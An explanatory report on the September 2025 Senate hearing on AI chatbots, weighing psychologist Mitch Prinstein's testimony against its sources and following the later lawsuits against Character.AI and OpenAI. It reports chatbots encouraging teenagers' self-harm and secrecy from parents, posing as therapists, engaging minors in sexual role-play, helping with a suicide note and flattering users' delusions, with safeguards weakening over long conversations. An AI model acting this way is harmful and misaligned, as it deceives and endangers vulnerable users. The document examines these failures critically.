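# The September 2025 Senate Hearing on AI Chatbots: Mitch Prinstein's Testimony, Its Setting and Its Aftermath

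## What the witnesses told the Senate

On 16 September 2025, a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing titled "Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots". Three parents described what had happened to their teenage sons after months of conversation with chatbots. Two specialists then testified: Robbie Torney, who tests chatbots for the nonprofit Common Sense Media, and Mitch Prinstein, a psychologist who spoke for the American Psychological Association (APA), the largest scientific and professional body for psychology in the US. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, called it the first major hearing US lawmakers had held on AI chatbot safety.

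The parents spoke about two products, ChatGPT and Character.AI. ChatGPT, made by OpenAI, is a general-purpose chatbot that people use for homework, writing and looking things up, and some also talk to it for company. Character.AI, made by Character Technologies, offers chatbots that play characters, such as a pop star, a romantic partner or a psychologist.

An AI companion is a chatbot that acts as a friend, partner or confidant rather than as a tool for tasks. Some products are built for this purpose, and a general-purpose chatbot becomes a companion when its user treats it as one. In his written testimony, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, Torney (2025) counted ChatGPT as a companion whenever a person turns to it for emotional support. His call to keep AI companions away from minors therefore applies to general-purpose chatbots used this way as well as to apps like Character.AI.

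### The subcommittee and the empty chairs

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism. Richard Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, was its ranking member, the senior member from the minority party. The Judiciary Committee's official transcript, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025), lists five other senators as present: Republicans Marsha Blackburn and Katie Britt, and Democrats Richard Blumenthal, Amy Klobuchar and Peter Welch. All five witnesses spoke under oath.

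Hawley had also invited the companies. He said he had asked Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, to come in person or send someone, and the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *ICYMI* (2025) confirms that Zuckerberg declined. No company representative testified, although OpenAI published its plans for teenage users that same morning. The senators who attended agreed before the first witness spoke that the companies were at fault. Hawley said in his opening statement that the companies' motive was profit, and Durbin compared them with the tobacco industry. The witnesses therefore faced sympathetic questions, and nobody cross-examined them on what they said about cause.

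### Three families

Two of the three sons had died by suicide. The third is alive, though some journalists covering the hearing reported three deaths. By then, all three families were suing the companies.

A mother from East Texas testified as Jane Doe. Her son, who has autism, downloaded Character.AI in 2023, when Apple's app store rated it suitable for ages 12 and up. She told the Senate Judiciary Committee panel that within months, a sociable boy who used to hug her while she cooked had become paranoid and withdrawn. He had panic attacks every day, lost 20 pounds and began to harm himself. The family had limited his screen time and set up parental controls, and he had no social media. Doe said the chatbot's messages encouraged the self-harm, blamed his parents for it and urged him to hide it from them. Other messages were sexual, and one described killing his parents as an understandable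 response to screen limits. A psychologist she consulted told her that a chatbot isn't real. At the time of the hearing, her son was living in a residential treatment centre under constant monitoring.

Megan Garcia, a lawyer from Orlando, Florida, lost her eldest son, Sewell Setzer III, in 2024, when he was 14. She testified that the chatbots he talked to on Character.AI engaged him in romantic and sexual role-play and that some claimed to be licensed psychotherapists. When he wrote about suicidal thoughts, the chatbots never told him that he was talking to a machine and needed human help. On his last night, a chatbot character urged him to "come home" to it. Garcia holds Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, responsible for his death. She said she had not been able to read everything he wrote because the company was treating the messages from his final minutes as trade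 secrets.

Matthew Raine, from Orange County, California, spoke about his son Adam, who died in April 2025 at the age of 16. Adam's parents had thought of ChatGPT as a study tool. They found the conversations only when they got into his phone after his death, expecting to find cyberbullying. Raine said that over six months ChatGPT had gone from a homework helper to a confidant and then a "suicide coach". He said it mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did. He also said it discouraged Adam from letting his family see the danger he was in and offered help with a suicide note. Klobuchar drew out a detail from Raine's written statement that ChatGPT had also referred Adam to a suicide hotline a number of times, but continued with the subject when he ignored the referrals.

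The chat records are good evidence of what the chatbots wrote but weaker evidence of how it affected users. Durbin asked the parents what the first warning sign had been, and all three said their sons had withdrawn from the family. Prinstein answered that some of these changes were early signs of depression, which could be either a result of long hours with a chatbot or the reason for them. Doe came closest to distinguishing cause from effect. She said that her son had never harmed himself before and that his first injuries dated from the same time as a message in which a character brought up self-harm. Raine was careful in one place to say only that he believes Adam would be alive if ChatGPT had answered differently at one point.

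### Torney's tests of Meta AI

Unlike the parents, Torney could offer evidence from a test that others can repeat. He is senior director of AI programs at Common Sense Media, which rates media and technology for families. The organisation worked with Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab for Mental Health Innovation to set up fake teen accounts and use them to raise self-harm, eating disorders, sex, dangerous advice and mental health crises with the leading chatbots. Common Sense Media (2025) published its results for Meta AI on 28 August, less than three weeks before the hearing.

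Meta AI is the chatbot inside Instagram, WhatsApp and Facebook, where it appears among a teenager's real contacts. Parents could not turn it off. Testers used accounts that gave their age as 14, and when their messages clearly concerned suicide or self-harm, only about one conversation in five led to an appropriate crisis response. In one exchange, a tester said they were about to kill themselves. Meta AI's reply urged the user to talk to someone but gave no crisis line, and it was followed by an assurance that the conversation was private. In another exchange, the chatbot joined in planning a double suicide. The published assessment, Common Sense Media's *Meta AI*, also describes the notes the system kept about one fictional girl. They recorded her hunger and her target weight but not that she loved her sister and liked history class, and later conversations returned to the weight.

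Torney told the senators that Meta claimed to have fixed such problems, but that his researchers had still gotten dangerous replies from the chatbot on 12 September and the night before the hearing. He had sent Meta the findings two business days before publication. He said that only Meta's crisis communications staff got in touch, not its safety team.

Torney did not say how many conversations lay behind his figure of "about one in five". The testers were looking for failures, so the figure describes how the safeguards performed when a supposed teenager raised suicide, not how often real teenagers receive such replies. Meta had made a similar objection to earlier Wall Street Journal reporting on sexual conversations with minors, and Blackburn read out its spokesman's description of that scenario as "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical". Failures in such tests still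 matter, because suicide safeguards are meant for rare conversations. The Washington Post reviewed Torney's tests and corroborated many of the results. Common Sense Media also found that Meta's filters caught sexual content on teenage accounts much better than before, though not always.

Torney's complaint went beyond Meta. When his testers described hallucinations and delusions to ChatGPT 5 and the teenage version of Google's Gemini, both gave admiring replies. Gemini's reply described a claimed power to see the future as "truly remarkable". Researchers call this tendency to agree with and praise the user sycophancy. Torney also said that safeguards fail when they are most needed because a long conversation pushes the safety instructions out of the model's working memory. If he is right, a short test will make a product that teenagers use for hours look safer than it is.

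A second round of tests followed the hearing. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025), dated 14 November, found that ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI and Anthropic's chatbot Claude had improved at handling explicit talk of suicide and self-harm. It still rated the risk of using them for mental health support as unacceptable because they missed signs of conditions such as eating disorders and psychosis. Meta told Education Week (2025) that the tests predated important updates. Outsiders may find such disputes hard to settle. In his 21 October answers to senators' written follow-up questions, known as questions for the record, Torney had warned Senator Chris Coons that the platforms' terms of service create legal uncertainty for anyone who tests them independently.

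### Prinstein's five points

Prinstein was the APA's chief of psychology. He had testified about social media and young people before the full Judiciary Committee on 14 February 2023, when he was the association's chief science officer. He began his 2025 testimony by reminding the senators how little federal action had followed. Chatbots worried him more than social media because people often do not know that they are dealing with AI, and because most parents have no experience with the products their children use.

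He presented his five points as conclusions from a health advisory, written by an expert panel, that the APA had issued that summer. The UNC School of Education's *Espelage joins APA advisory panel on report calling for guardrails* (2025) gives its release date as 3 June. Nesi, a panel member, went through its ten recommendations in *What should we do about kids and AI?* In several of them, the panel asks developers to treat adolescents differently from adults by reminding them that a chatbot is not a person, limiting harmful content, getting health information right and protecting their data and likenesses. Others concern help for parents, AI lessons in schools and money for research, and one encourages uses of AI that help adolescents learn. Prinstein had recommended AI for starting a project or brainstorming in an interview with Chatterjee (2025) for *A new health advisory calls on AI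 developers to protect young people*, but he mentioned the benefits only in passing in his five minutes before the Senate.

That remark was part of his first point, which was about toys. The American Psychological Association's advisory, *Artificial Intelligence and Adolescent Well-being* (2025), covers people from 10 to 25, so toys are not really its subject. Prinstein was talking about teddy bears and film characters with a chatbot inside, for infants and toddlers. He argued that small children need close ties with human adults to learn language and to regulate stress, and that a toy that knows the child's name may get in the way. This part of his written testimony, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (Prinstein, 2025), drew on a meeting of experts that Harvard and Boston Children's Hospital had organised. One of the meeting's concerns was that a child whom an adult is mistreating may well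 confide in the toy, and it is unclear what would happen next.

The second point was central to his case. At puberty, the brain regions that drive the craving for attention and approval develop quickly, while the prefrontal cortex, which restrains impulses, does not mature until the mid-twenties. Prinstein called the result "all gas pedal and weak brakes". A chatbot that always agrees, which he called "obsequious", gives endless approval. In his account, this leads to two kinds of harm. Time with a chatbot replaces time with people, so teenagers get less practice in dealing with them. The conversations themselves are also harmful, because a companion that never disagrees cannot teach anyone to compromise. He also described a loop in which awkward teenagers retreat to a chatbot, fall further behind in social skills, meet more rejection and retreat again.

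Prinstein conceded to Britt that research on the long-term effects of AI had barely begun. He argued in writing that Congress need not wait for it, because decades of work on child development already show what the dangers are. His argument relies much more on what psychologists know about human friendships than on studies of chatbots.

His remaining points were more about law than psychology. He said that companies can do almost anything they like with what teenagers tell a chatbot, under terms that teenagers cannot understand. He also said that deepfakes, realistic fake images or videos of a real person, put anyone who has posted a photograph at risk of appearing in synthetic pornography, and that chatbots pose as psychologists. Most states reserve the title "psychologist" for people with a licence but let anyone use "therapist", so a chatbot that calls itself a therapist may mislead a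 teenager without breaking a licensing rule. The APA had already asked the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, to investigate.

Prinstein told Klobuchar that the problem was not content, meaning that the harm comes from the programming that keeps young people engaged and makes them believe they are talking to a human. The distinction matters legally because companies claim that the First Amendment protects what their chatbots write. But it fits awkwardly with the rest of the hearing, where the most damaging evidence from both the parents and Torney was the content of chatbots' messages.

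### What they wanted done

Prinstein sorted his written recommendations to Congress into four groups.

- For chatbots in general, he wanted a ban on posing as a licensed professional, a clear and persistent notice that the user is dealing with AI, and openness about training data so that outsiders can check it for bias and accuracy. In high-stakes uses such as mental health care, a qualified human should stay involved.
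- To protect the young, independent testers should examine any system that minors may use for harm to their psychological and social development, before its release. The most protective settings should be the default. Schools should teach AI literacy with federal money.
- On research, he asked for sustained federal funding of independent longitudinal studies, which follow the same people over time, and for access to company data. In his later written answers Prinstein explained what he had in mind: with users' consent, researchers would link anonymised chatbot records to surveys or health records.
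- A privacy law should forbid the sale of data that AI systems collect from minors, along with any unapproved commercial use. It should let victims of deepfakes sue, and it should cover data from wearable devices that can reveal a person's mental state.

None of the four groups includes a ban on AI companions for minors. That difference became clear when Britt, with a minute left, asked each witness what they most wanted from Congress or the companies.

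Doe asked for safeguards before a product reaches the market, so that parents can trust its age rating. Garcia wanted proper age verification to keep everyone under 18 off chatbots, and wanted the companies to release their own research. Raine called parental controls "the very, very minimum". He did not want 20-year-olds to have the conversations his son had either, and he pointed out that ChatGPT already refused to discuss some political topics, so OpenAI could evidently make it refuse those conversations too. Torney asked for "Robust age assurance and no AI companions for minors." Age assurance means any method of establishing a user's age, from checking documents to estimating it from behaviour.

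Prinstein recommended four measures to the Senate Judiciary Committee panel. He said young users should get frequent reminders that AI is not human, and chatbots should not be able to call themselves therapists or mental health professionals. That wording covers chatbots that don't claim a license, which his written proposal to ban posing as a "licensed" professional might have missed. He also said companies should not use or sell children's data, and Congress should determine who is liable when AI causes harm. His written recommendations had asked for this only in the case of deepfakes. Garcia's proposal would end a 15-year-old's access to chatbots altogether, and Torney's would end access to them as companions. Prinstein's measures would let the same teenager keep talking to a chatbot, with reminders that it is not human.

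## How well the evidence supports Prinstein's claims

Whether Prinstein's measures are too weak or too strict depends on how much harm conversations with chatbots do. His account of that harm is an inference from older research to products that most teenagers had known for less than three years. In outline, Prinstein argues as follows:

1. Adolescents crave approval and have trouble restraining their impulses.
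2. Chatbots supply approval without limit, so adolescents keep talking to them.
3. Time with a chatbot replaces time with people, which is where adolescents learn social skills.
4. Adolescents who get on badly with their peers tend to do worse as adults.
5. So heavy use of chatbots threatens adolescents' development and their later lives.

Prinstein's claims about the brain and about peers are the best supported. He cites work from 2002 onward on the slow growth of the prefrontal cortex and on teenagers' sensitivity to what others think of them. He also reports that adolescents who do well with their peers have less anxiety, depression and substance abuse over the next forty years, earn more and live longer, citing a review he co-wrote and his own book for general readers, *Popular*. The findings about peers are associations, and friendship may not explain the whole link, because a difficult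 home can lead someone to lose friends as a teenager and a job later on.

The research on approval that Prinstein cites concerns approval from other people, such as "likes" on social media, so it supports his claims about chatbots less directly. Praise from a chatbot may affect teenagers differently if they know it comes from a program. Prinstein would probably reply that many forget this or never knew it, and he describes chatbots that claim their own parents are calling them to dinner. But a teenager who opens ChatGPT to talk about a breakup knows that it is a program.

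It is well established that chatbots flatter their users. Prinstein cites a preprint on sycophancy in language models, and Torney's tests also support this. But testing a chatbot's replies cannot show whether the flattery is what keeps teenagers talking.

Chatbots reduce a teenager's practice with people only if the teenager would otherwise have spent that time with people, rather than watching television, for example. Prinstein's point that every hour with a chatbot is an hour without people therefore does not by itself show that chatbots displace such practice. He adds that replacing human contact with technology contributes to loneliness and polarisation, but one of his sources is a book from 2018, four years before the release of ChatGPT.

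Senator Adam Schiff later asked in writing what effects experts expect in adulthood. In *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots: Questions for the Record*, Prinstein (2025) replied that he expected trouble with romantic partners, colleagues and children, and a higher risk of loneliness and depression. He called these "theory-based predictions" that only longitudinal research could turn into hard evidence. That description is fair, and more modest than the tone of his testimony.

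### How many children use AI companions

Prinstein warned the senators in a footnote that some of his sources were preprints and preliminary data under review, because research cannot keep up with the technology. His figures on use have problems that this warning does not cover.

Prinstein wrote that more than half of young people interact with chatbots at least a few times a month. That figure and the claim that three in four teenagers have used AI companions both come from Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), a survey of 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17. Of all the teenagers surveyed, 72% had ever used an AI companion and 52% used one at least a few times a month.

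The survey defined companions broadly, as "digital friends or characters" that a person can text or talk with at any time, according to Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025). Character.AI and Replika were examples, but ChatGPT and Claude also counted if a teenager used them as companions. Homework helpers and voice assistants that only answer questions did not count. The 72% also includes anyone who tried Character.AI only once. Robb, a co-author, told Education Week that the result was high enough to make him wonder whether some teenagers had confused companions with ordinary chatbots, though he still thought that a lot of children were using companions.

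A record of what children do on their phones avoids some of these problems. Maheux, Akre-Bhide and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications Use Among US Youth*, analysed data from Aura, an app that parents install to monitor a child's devices. The data covered 6,488 American children aged 4 to 17 from September 2024 to April 2025. About 32% of them had used a generative AI app.

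Prinstein had seen this study as an unpublished manuscript and took from it the claim that, on preliminary data, companion apps "account for over 40% of the AI apps children use". The figure is a share of app titles, though readers will naturally take it as a share of use. Seventeen AI apps had ten or more users in the sample, and the makers of seven of them (41%) market them for companionship. ChatGPT reached 79% of the children who used any AI app, while the most popular companion app, PolyBuzz, reached 8%, and Character.AI reached 6%. This comparison may favour ChatGPT a little, because the researchers could also detect it from network traffic. Together, the seven companion apps reached at most a fifth of AI users and 6.5% of the whole sample. Contemporary Pediatrics (2026) correctly described the 41% as a share of the top apps.

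Interviews can mislead in the same direction. CBS News reported that Eva Telzer, a co-author of the study, found in focus groups that SpicyChat AI, a role-playing app for adults, was one of the top apps among teenagers. The app had only 17 users in the Aura data.

For the argument about displacement, time spent matters more than the number of users. Among children who used AI apps, Maheux and colleagues found a median of 0.18 minutes (about eleven seconds) a day. The mean was 2.37 minutes, because a few children used the apps a great deal, one for almost three hours a day. For every 100 minutes on social apps, the children spent 1.5 on AI. Children who spent longer on social apps also tended to spend slightly longer on AI. This gives no sign that chatbots were replacing online contact with friends, although heavy phone users may do more of everything.

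These figures probably understate use, because for most apps the software registered only activity on a special keyboard and would miss time spent reading or talking aloud. Families who pay for monitoring may also not be typical. Still, eleven seconds a day is too little to displace other activities, so any harm from displacement would be among the small group of heavy users.

Prinstein also cited the manuscript for the claim that over half of American adolescents over 13 use generative AI. In the published data the share is 42% at ages 13 and 14 and 50% at ages 15 to 17, or 45% overall. More recent figures cover chatbots or AI in general, not companions specifically. Nearly a third of the 1,458 teenagers the Pew Research Center surveyed in autumn 2025 used chatbots daily, according to Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily*. Common Sense Media (2026) surveyed 1,204 children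 aged 9 to 17 and found that a higher share, 86%, used AI in some form.

The claim about small children differs most from its source. In his section on ages 0 to 6, Prinstein wrote that almost half of all young children rely on AI daily. The paper he cited, *Use of Voice Assistants and Generative AI by Children and Families* (Bickham, Schwamm and colleagues, 2024), surveyed 1,447 parents with a child aged 3 to 12 who already used a voice assistant such as Siri or Alexa. Parents with several such children answered about the one who used it most. Of these children, 48% used an assistant on a smartphone at least once a day. The figure for those aged 3 to 5 was 40%.

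So "almost half" describes the keenest users up to age 12 in households that already had the technology. Bickham and colleagues did not ask about infants or children who never use voice assistants. Asking Alexa for a song is also very different from interacting with the talking teddy bear that Prinstein was worried about.

### Whether young people trust AI more than adults

Prinstein gave two references for his claim that emerging research suggests children and adolescents confide in AI more readily than in trusted adults, and believe it over their parents and teachers. Neither reference supports this claim, which would matter a great deal if he could establish it.

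The first is a paper on adolescent social media use and mental health, which he cites as article 108223 in volume 156 of *Computers in Human Behavior*. The bibliographic database dblp lists a paper about the metaverse under that number, and its list for the volume, published in 2024, has no article with the title Prinstein gave. Even if the paper appeared elsewhere, a study of social media would be an odd source for a comparison between AI and parents. The volume does include a different paper on social media use, social skills and offline friendships from age 10 to 18. Research on chatbots at the same ages would bear directly on displacement.

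The other reference is to *Developmental Considerations and Practical Recommendations for Parents and Early Childhood Educators* (2025), a guide for parents and teachers of children up to the age of eight. Prinstein credits it to Masten and Cicchetti, but Delaney and Chen wrote it. They cite a finding that children are more likely to trust AI with human-like features, and they report that children of six to eight begin to see AI agents as flawed and breakable. They do not compare trust in AI with trust in parents or teachers.

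There is some evidence for a weaker claim. In October 2026, Children and Screens, an institute that funds research on digital media and childhood, published *Chatbots, AI Companions, and Youth*, a summary of the field. It reports that children's trust in conversational AI grows as they use it. Nearly a third of teenagers find talking to AI at least as satisfying as talking to people, and have turned to it instead of a person about something serious. For those teenagers, a chatbot has replaced at least one human conversation, which is closer to displacement than anything in the usage figures. This does not show that teenagers in general trust chatbots more than they trust their parents.

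### Loneliness and mental health

Prinstein covered the evidence on loneliness in two sentences. He wrote that some research with adults finds that AI companions reduce loneliness in the short term, while other longitudinal work finds that lonely people turn to companions and become lonelier over time. He added that cross-sectional studies, which measure each person once, "consistently" show that adolescents who use AI for companionship are lonelier and have worse mental health.

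Prinstein's only reference for these claims is a manuscript by Maheux, Maes and Buck that was unpublished at the time and has "young adults" in its title. The *Journal of Adolescent Health* has since published it. RESIC's *New article publication* (2026), a summary from a research centre at the Université libre de Bruxelles, reports that young adults who used generative AI for social and emotional support had more depression and anxiety. It also reports that using AI for emotional support was linked to loneliness among men, and that young adults who used AI for learning and exploration had less depression, anxiety and loneliness.

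The paper's own findings concern young adults, so they cannot show what research with adolescents consistently finds, though the paper may well review other people's studies of adolescents. Prinstein nevertheless repeated the claim in his written answers, as a reason for parents to watch for growing loneliness in a child who relies on a chatbot.

Another difficulty is that people who are already unhappy may go to chatbots for help, as some evidence suggests. Neuroscience News' *Young People Turn to AI for Mental Health Support* reports that, in an analysis of the 2024–2025 Healthy Minds Study, college students with severe depression, anxiety or suicidality were twice as likely as others to use generative AI for mental health support. We would see this correlation if chatbots harmed nobody, but also if Prinstein is right that retreating to a chatbot leaves awkward teenagers worse off, so we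 can't use it to tell which is true.

The same analysis puts use among college students in general at 18%. Prinstein had told the senators that his students said almost everyone they knew used AI for psychological support. He presented this as an anecdote and said he had not yet seen epidemiological data.

Studies of apps built for mental health provide little evidence about harm. *Generative AI in Youth Mental Health Apps*, a 2026 review, found that all the apps in the studies it covered had safety features such as crisis detection and referral, but none of the studies systematically measured harmful effects as an outcome. A good result in such a study therefore shows that an app helped some users, but not whether it made others worse.

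AI may also benefit young people, and Prinstein's theory does not predict all of the possible benefits. The Society for Research in Child Development (SRCD, 2026) reported in a briefing that children can learn from AI tutors, especially when these supplement a human teacher. AI may also give some children, including autistic children, practice in communicating, which the society advised should be structured and suited to the child's stage of development. Young people also ask AI about health and relationships when they are reluctant to ask an adult.

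Children and Screens similarly says that robots that help autistic children may improve attention, communication and social interaction, but may also reinforce the avoidance of difficult social experiences. Prinstein has a very similar fear about AI companions. The same tool might help one child practice for meeting people and help another avoid them, and an average across both would not show the difference.

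### Acting before the long-term studies exist

Prinstein argued that Congress should not wait for long-term studies because waiting leaves children as the subjects of an uncontrolled experiment. He also warned against repeating the country's mistake with social media. The two works he cited for that comparison, from 2008 and 2014, deal with online predators and with sexual and aggressive risks, and have little to do with the chatbot design features that worry him.

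Prinstein is clearly right that a legislature that insisted on long-term studies would never regulate anything new in time. A study that followed today's 14-year-olds to the age of 30 would report its results in the 2040s, on products that nobody would still be using.

But researchers can also gather evidence without long-term studies, as Prinstein's own answers show. When Senator Chris Coons asked what research was most needed, Prinstein put longitudinal studies of diverse groups of children first. He also proposed an experiment in which adolescents handle a disagreement with either a human or an agreeable chatbot, after which researchers measure their problem-solving and emotional control. He suggested sending standard descriptions of psychological symptoms to various chatbots and grading their advice. Other studies would examine whether AI toys disturb the bond between small children and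 their parents, and whether chatbots give worse medical advice when only the patient's race or gender changes.

Several of these studies would take months rather than decades. The experiment on disagreement would test the weakest part of Prinstein's argument, where he extends claims about human approval to approval from a chatbot. There is therefore a stronger case for acting before the longitudinal results arrive than before any results do.

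How much evidence a rule needs also depends on how much harm it would do if the theory were wrong. Neither a notice that the user is talking to AI nor a ban on chatbots that call themselves therapists would do much harm. Both are justified by an objection to deception that would hold even if displacement never happened. Prinstein also told Senator Cory Booker that the law must require developers to make chatbots less sycophantic, since parents cannot switch that feature off. This requirement depends more on his theory, but less flattery is unlikely to harm teenagers. Keeping minors away from companions altogether, as Torney wanted, needs better evidence than these other rules, because it would also remove whatever help isolated teenagers get from them.

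Specialists on children and AI differ in much the same way. James Steyer, founder of Common Sense Media, treats displacement as a fact. In Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), he described a generation that is replacing human connection with machines. A survey of how many teenagers have tried a companion cannot show nearly that much. Delaney and Chen, writing before the hearing and about younger children, rejected the choice between "feeding the machine" and giving up AI completely. They wanted adults to take part when children use AI, and advised against conversational devices without a body, such as smart speakers, for children under three. Steyer could answer that no adult is taking part when a teenager is alone with a phone at night.

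Maheux and colleagues point to a narrower policy. They want research on how young users differ, because most use AI briefly and a few use it heavily. Some of Prinstein's suggestions to Schiff would suit that pattern. A chatbot could suggest a break and time with another person after a long session, and a parent could get an alert when a child's use was well above its usual level. He also wanted developers to detect when a teenager retreats to the chatbot after a rejection, which would require them to analyse the intimate conversations that he wants the law to protect.

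Without the companies' help, researchers have begun to study what young people write to chatbots. In *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots*, Maheux, Boeldt and colleagues (2026) sorted by topic what 3,363 American children and teenagers had typed into AI apps. This lets researchers distinguish homework from confiding, which they couldn't do from minutes of use alone. But the keystroke data include only the young person's side of the conversation. To study the chatbots' replies, researchers would need the fuller records that Prinstein asked Congress to open to them.

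## The lawsuits and what the companies changed

Lawsuits can produce records that researchers cannot get, because each side must hand over relevant documents before trial, a stage called discovery. Garcia told the Senate panel that she learned through her suit that Sewell had written other messages in the minutes before he died, although she had not been allowed to read them. Records from the families' cases could therefore answer questions that surveys and usage data do not. They have answered few so far, because Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle and OpenAI is still contesting the claims against it.

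### Three suits over Character.AI

Garcia sued in October 2024 in federal court in the Middle District of Florida. She named as defendants Character Technologies, its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, which had brought both men back in 2024 in a $2.7 billion deal. According to *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech*, her claims included product liability, negligence, wrongful death and breach of Florida's law against deceptive trade practices. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the chatbot is a service and that the First Amendment protects what it produces.

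A judge ruling on a request to dismiss a case assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks whether the law would then offer a remedy. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group that represented Garcia, explained that Google stayed in the case because she had sufficiently alleged that it gave Character.AI significant help and knew of the dangers. The founders stayed in because of their personal role in the product. The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) records that the defence then sought permission for an early appeal, which the court refused in July.

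The case never reached a jury. *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (Duffy) cites a filing of 7 January 2026 that shows an agreement between Garcia and all the defendants, who also settled four other cases. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) described the agreement as one "in principle". The Florida court dismissed the suit and gave the parties 90 days, which ended in April, to complete the settlement or show good cause to reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026).

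Jane Doe sued the same defendants in a federal court in Texas in late 2024. The dispute was largely about whether a court would hear the case. Character Technologies insisted on arbitration, in which an arbitrator decides the case instead of a court, usually in private. Doe told the Senate panel that the company relied on a contract her son had supposedly accepted at 15, which also capped the company's liability at $100. American law generally lets minors back out of contracts, though courts have disagreed about how this applies to online terms. Doe said the company forced the case into arbitration and then refused to take part. She said it also made her son give a deposition, or sworn testimony before trial, while he was in a mental health institution and against the advice of the staff treating him.

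Senator Booker later asked Prinstein whether Congress should ban forced arbitration in cases involving AI and minors, but Prinstein declined to answer because the question was outside his expertise. Doe's case probably ended with the others in January. *Google and Character.AI negotiate first major settlements in teen chatbot death cases* describes one of the suits, over a 17-year-old user, in terms that match her testimony.

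On the day of the hearing, the parents of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado who died by suicide in 2023, filed another suit in federal court in Colorado against Character Technologies, its founders and Google. They alleged that she had told a Character.AI chatbot about her suicidal thoughts and that the app had not alerted anyone. *Google, Character.AI To Settle Suicide, Violent Content Suits* (Kang, 2026) reported that the January settlements cover the suicides of two teenagers. One is Sewell Setzer, and the other is most likely Juliana.

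### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 26 August 2025, three weeks before the hearing. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) called the case the first of its kind against the company. The defendants are several OpenAI companies, their chief executive Sam Altman, and employees and investors whose names the Raines did not yet know.

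The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* lists seven claims and asks for a jury trial. Four allege defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict product liability and negligence. A fifth relies on California's unfair competition law. The wrongful death claim covers the parents' own loss, and a "survival action" lets them pursue claims that Adam could have brought himself.

In November 2025, OpenAI responded to the lawsuit by denying liability. It argued that Adam had misused ChatGPT, whose terms require users under 18 to have a parent's consent, and that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites 'misuse' of ChatGPT* reports OpenAI's claim that the chatbot directed him to sources of help more than 100 times. The company also said the Raines had quoted parts of his chats that needed more context. It filed that context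 under seal, so the public can't check it.

The Raines' lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for "engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act," in an email quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine's ChatGPT Rule Violations*. A weakness of the misuse defence is that makers generally have to plan for misuse they can foresee.

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. With about 800 million users, that is more than a million people a week.

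Seven other people or families suing OpenAI then asked the California courts to join their cases with the Raines', and four more suits were filed before the hearing on that request. OpenAI supported the request. The Raines opposed it because they had filed first and had the most to lose from waiting for the others. The Superior Court of California's *Order re* (2026), dated 3 February, joined all twelve cases in San Francisco and paused them until a judge was assigned.

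By 1 December 2026, 33 coordinated suits were before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, published the same day, described the families as still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

States have also sued OpenAI. Florida did so in June 2026, and eight more states filed coordinated suits on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims, including the 12+ and 13+ age ratings it gave its app. They also accuse it of using sycophancy and imitated emotion to make users dependent, and of collecting children's data without proper consent. Texas brought a similar suit against OpenAI and Altman that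 month, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

### Product, speech and cause

Whether a chatbot is a product matters because the maker of a defective product can be liable even if it took reasonable care, while someone who sues over a service usually has to prove carelessness. Judge Conway treated Character.AI as a product for Garcia's claims because they concerned specific design features. OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service" in its filings. The National Law Review shows that courts have split on this question over social media. In 2023 one California court dismissed a negligent design claim because Facebook was more like a service, while a federal court in the same state examined each disputed feature separately. If OpenAI persuades the court that ChatGPT is a service, the Raines' negligence claims might also fail.

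Conway accepted that Character Technologies could assert its users' First Amendment right to receive speech, but she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. This was narrower than Bloomberg Government's report that she had rejected the argument that the First Amendment protects chatbot output. The settlement left open whether the output is speech.

OpenAI also relies on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from suits over content that other people publish. That protection fits a chatbot's replies poorly because the company's own system writes them. Plaintiffs try to avoid both defences by suing over the chatbot's design. The petition to join the California cases lists ChatGPT's memory for intimate details, its human mannerisms, its sycophancy and its constant availability. This argument resembles Prinstein's claim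 that the problem is not content, and the chat records pose the same difficulty for it.

Causation may be the hardest part to prove. In California, a plaintiff has to show that the defect was a substantial factor in the death, but not that it was the only one. OpenAI's evidence that Adam was already suicidal would therefore not settle the matter, since a product can make an existing danger worse. Message counts do not settle it either, since OpenAI can point to the number of referrals to help, while the Raines can point to the number of mentions of suicide. A jury would have to consider what would probably have happened if the chatbot had ended those conversations or brought in a person.

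The failure-to-warn claim is simpler. It depends on whether Adam's parents would have acted differently if they had known the risk. They can plausibly say they would have, because they thought he was using a study tool.

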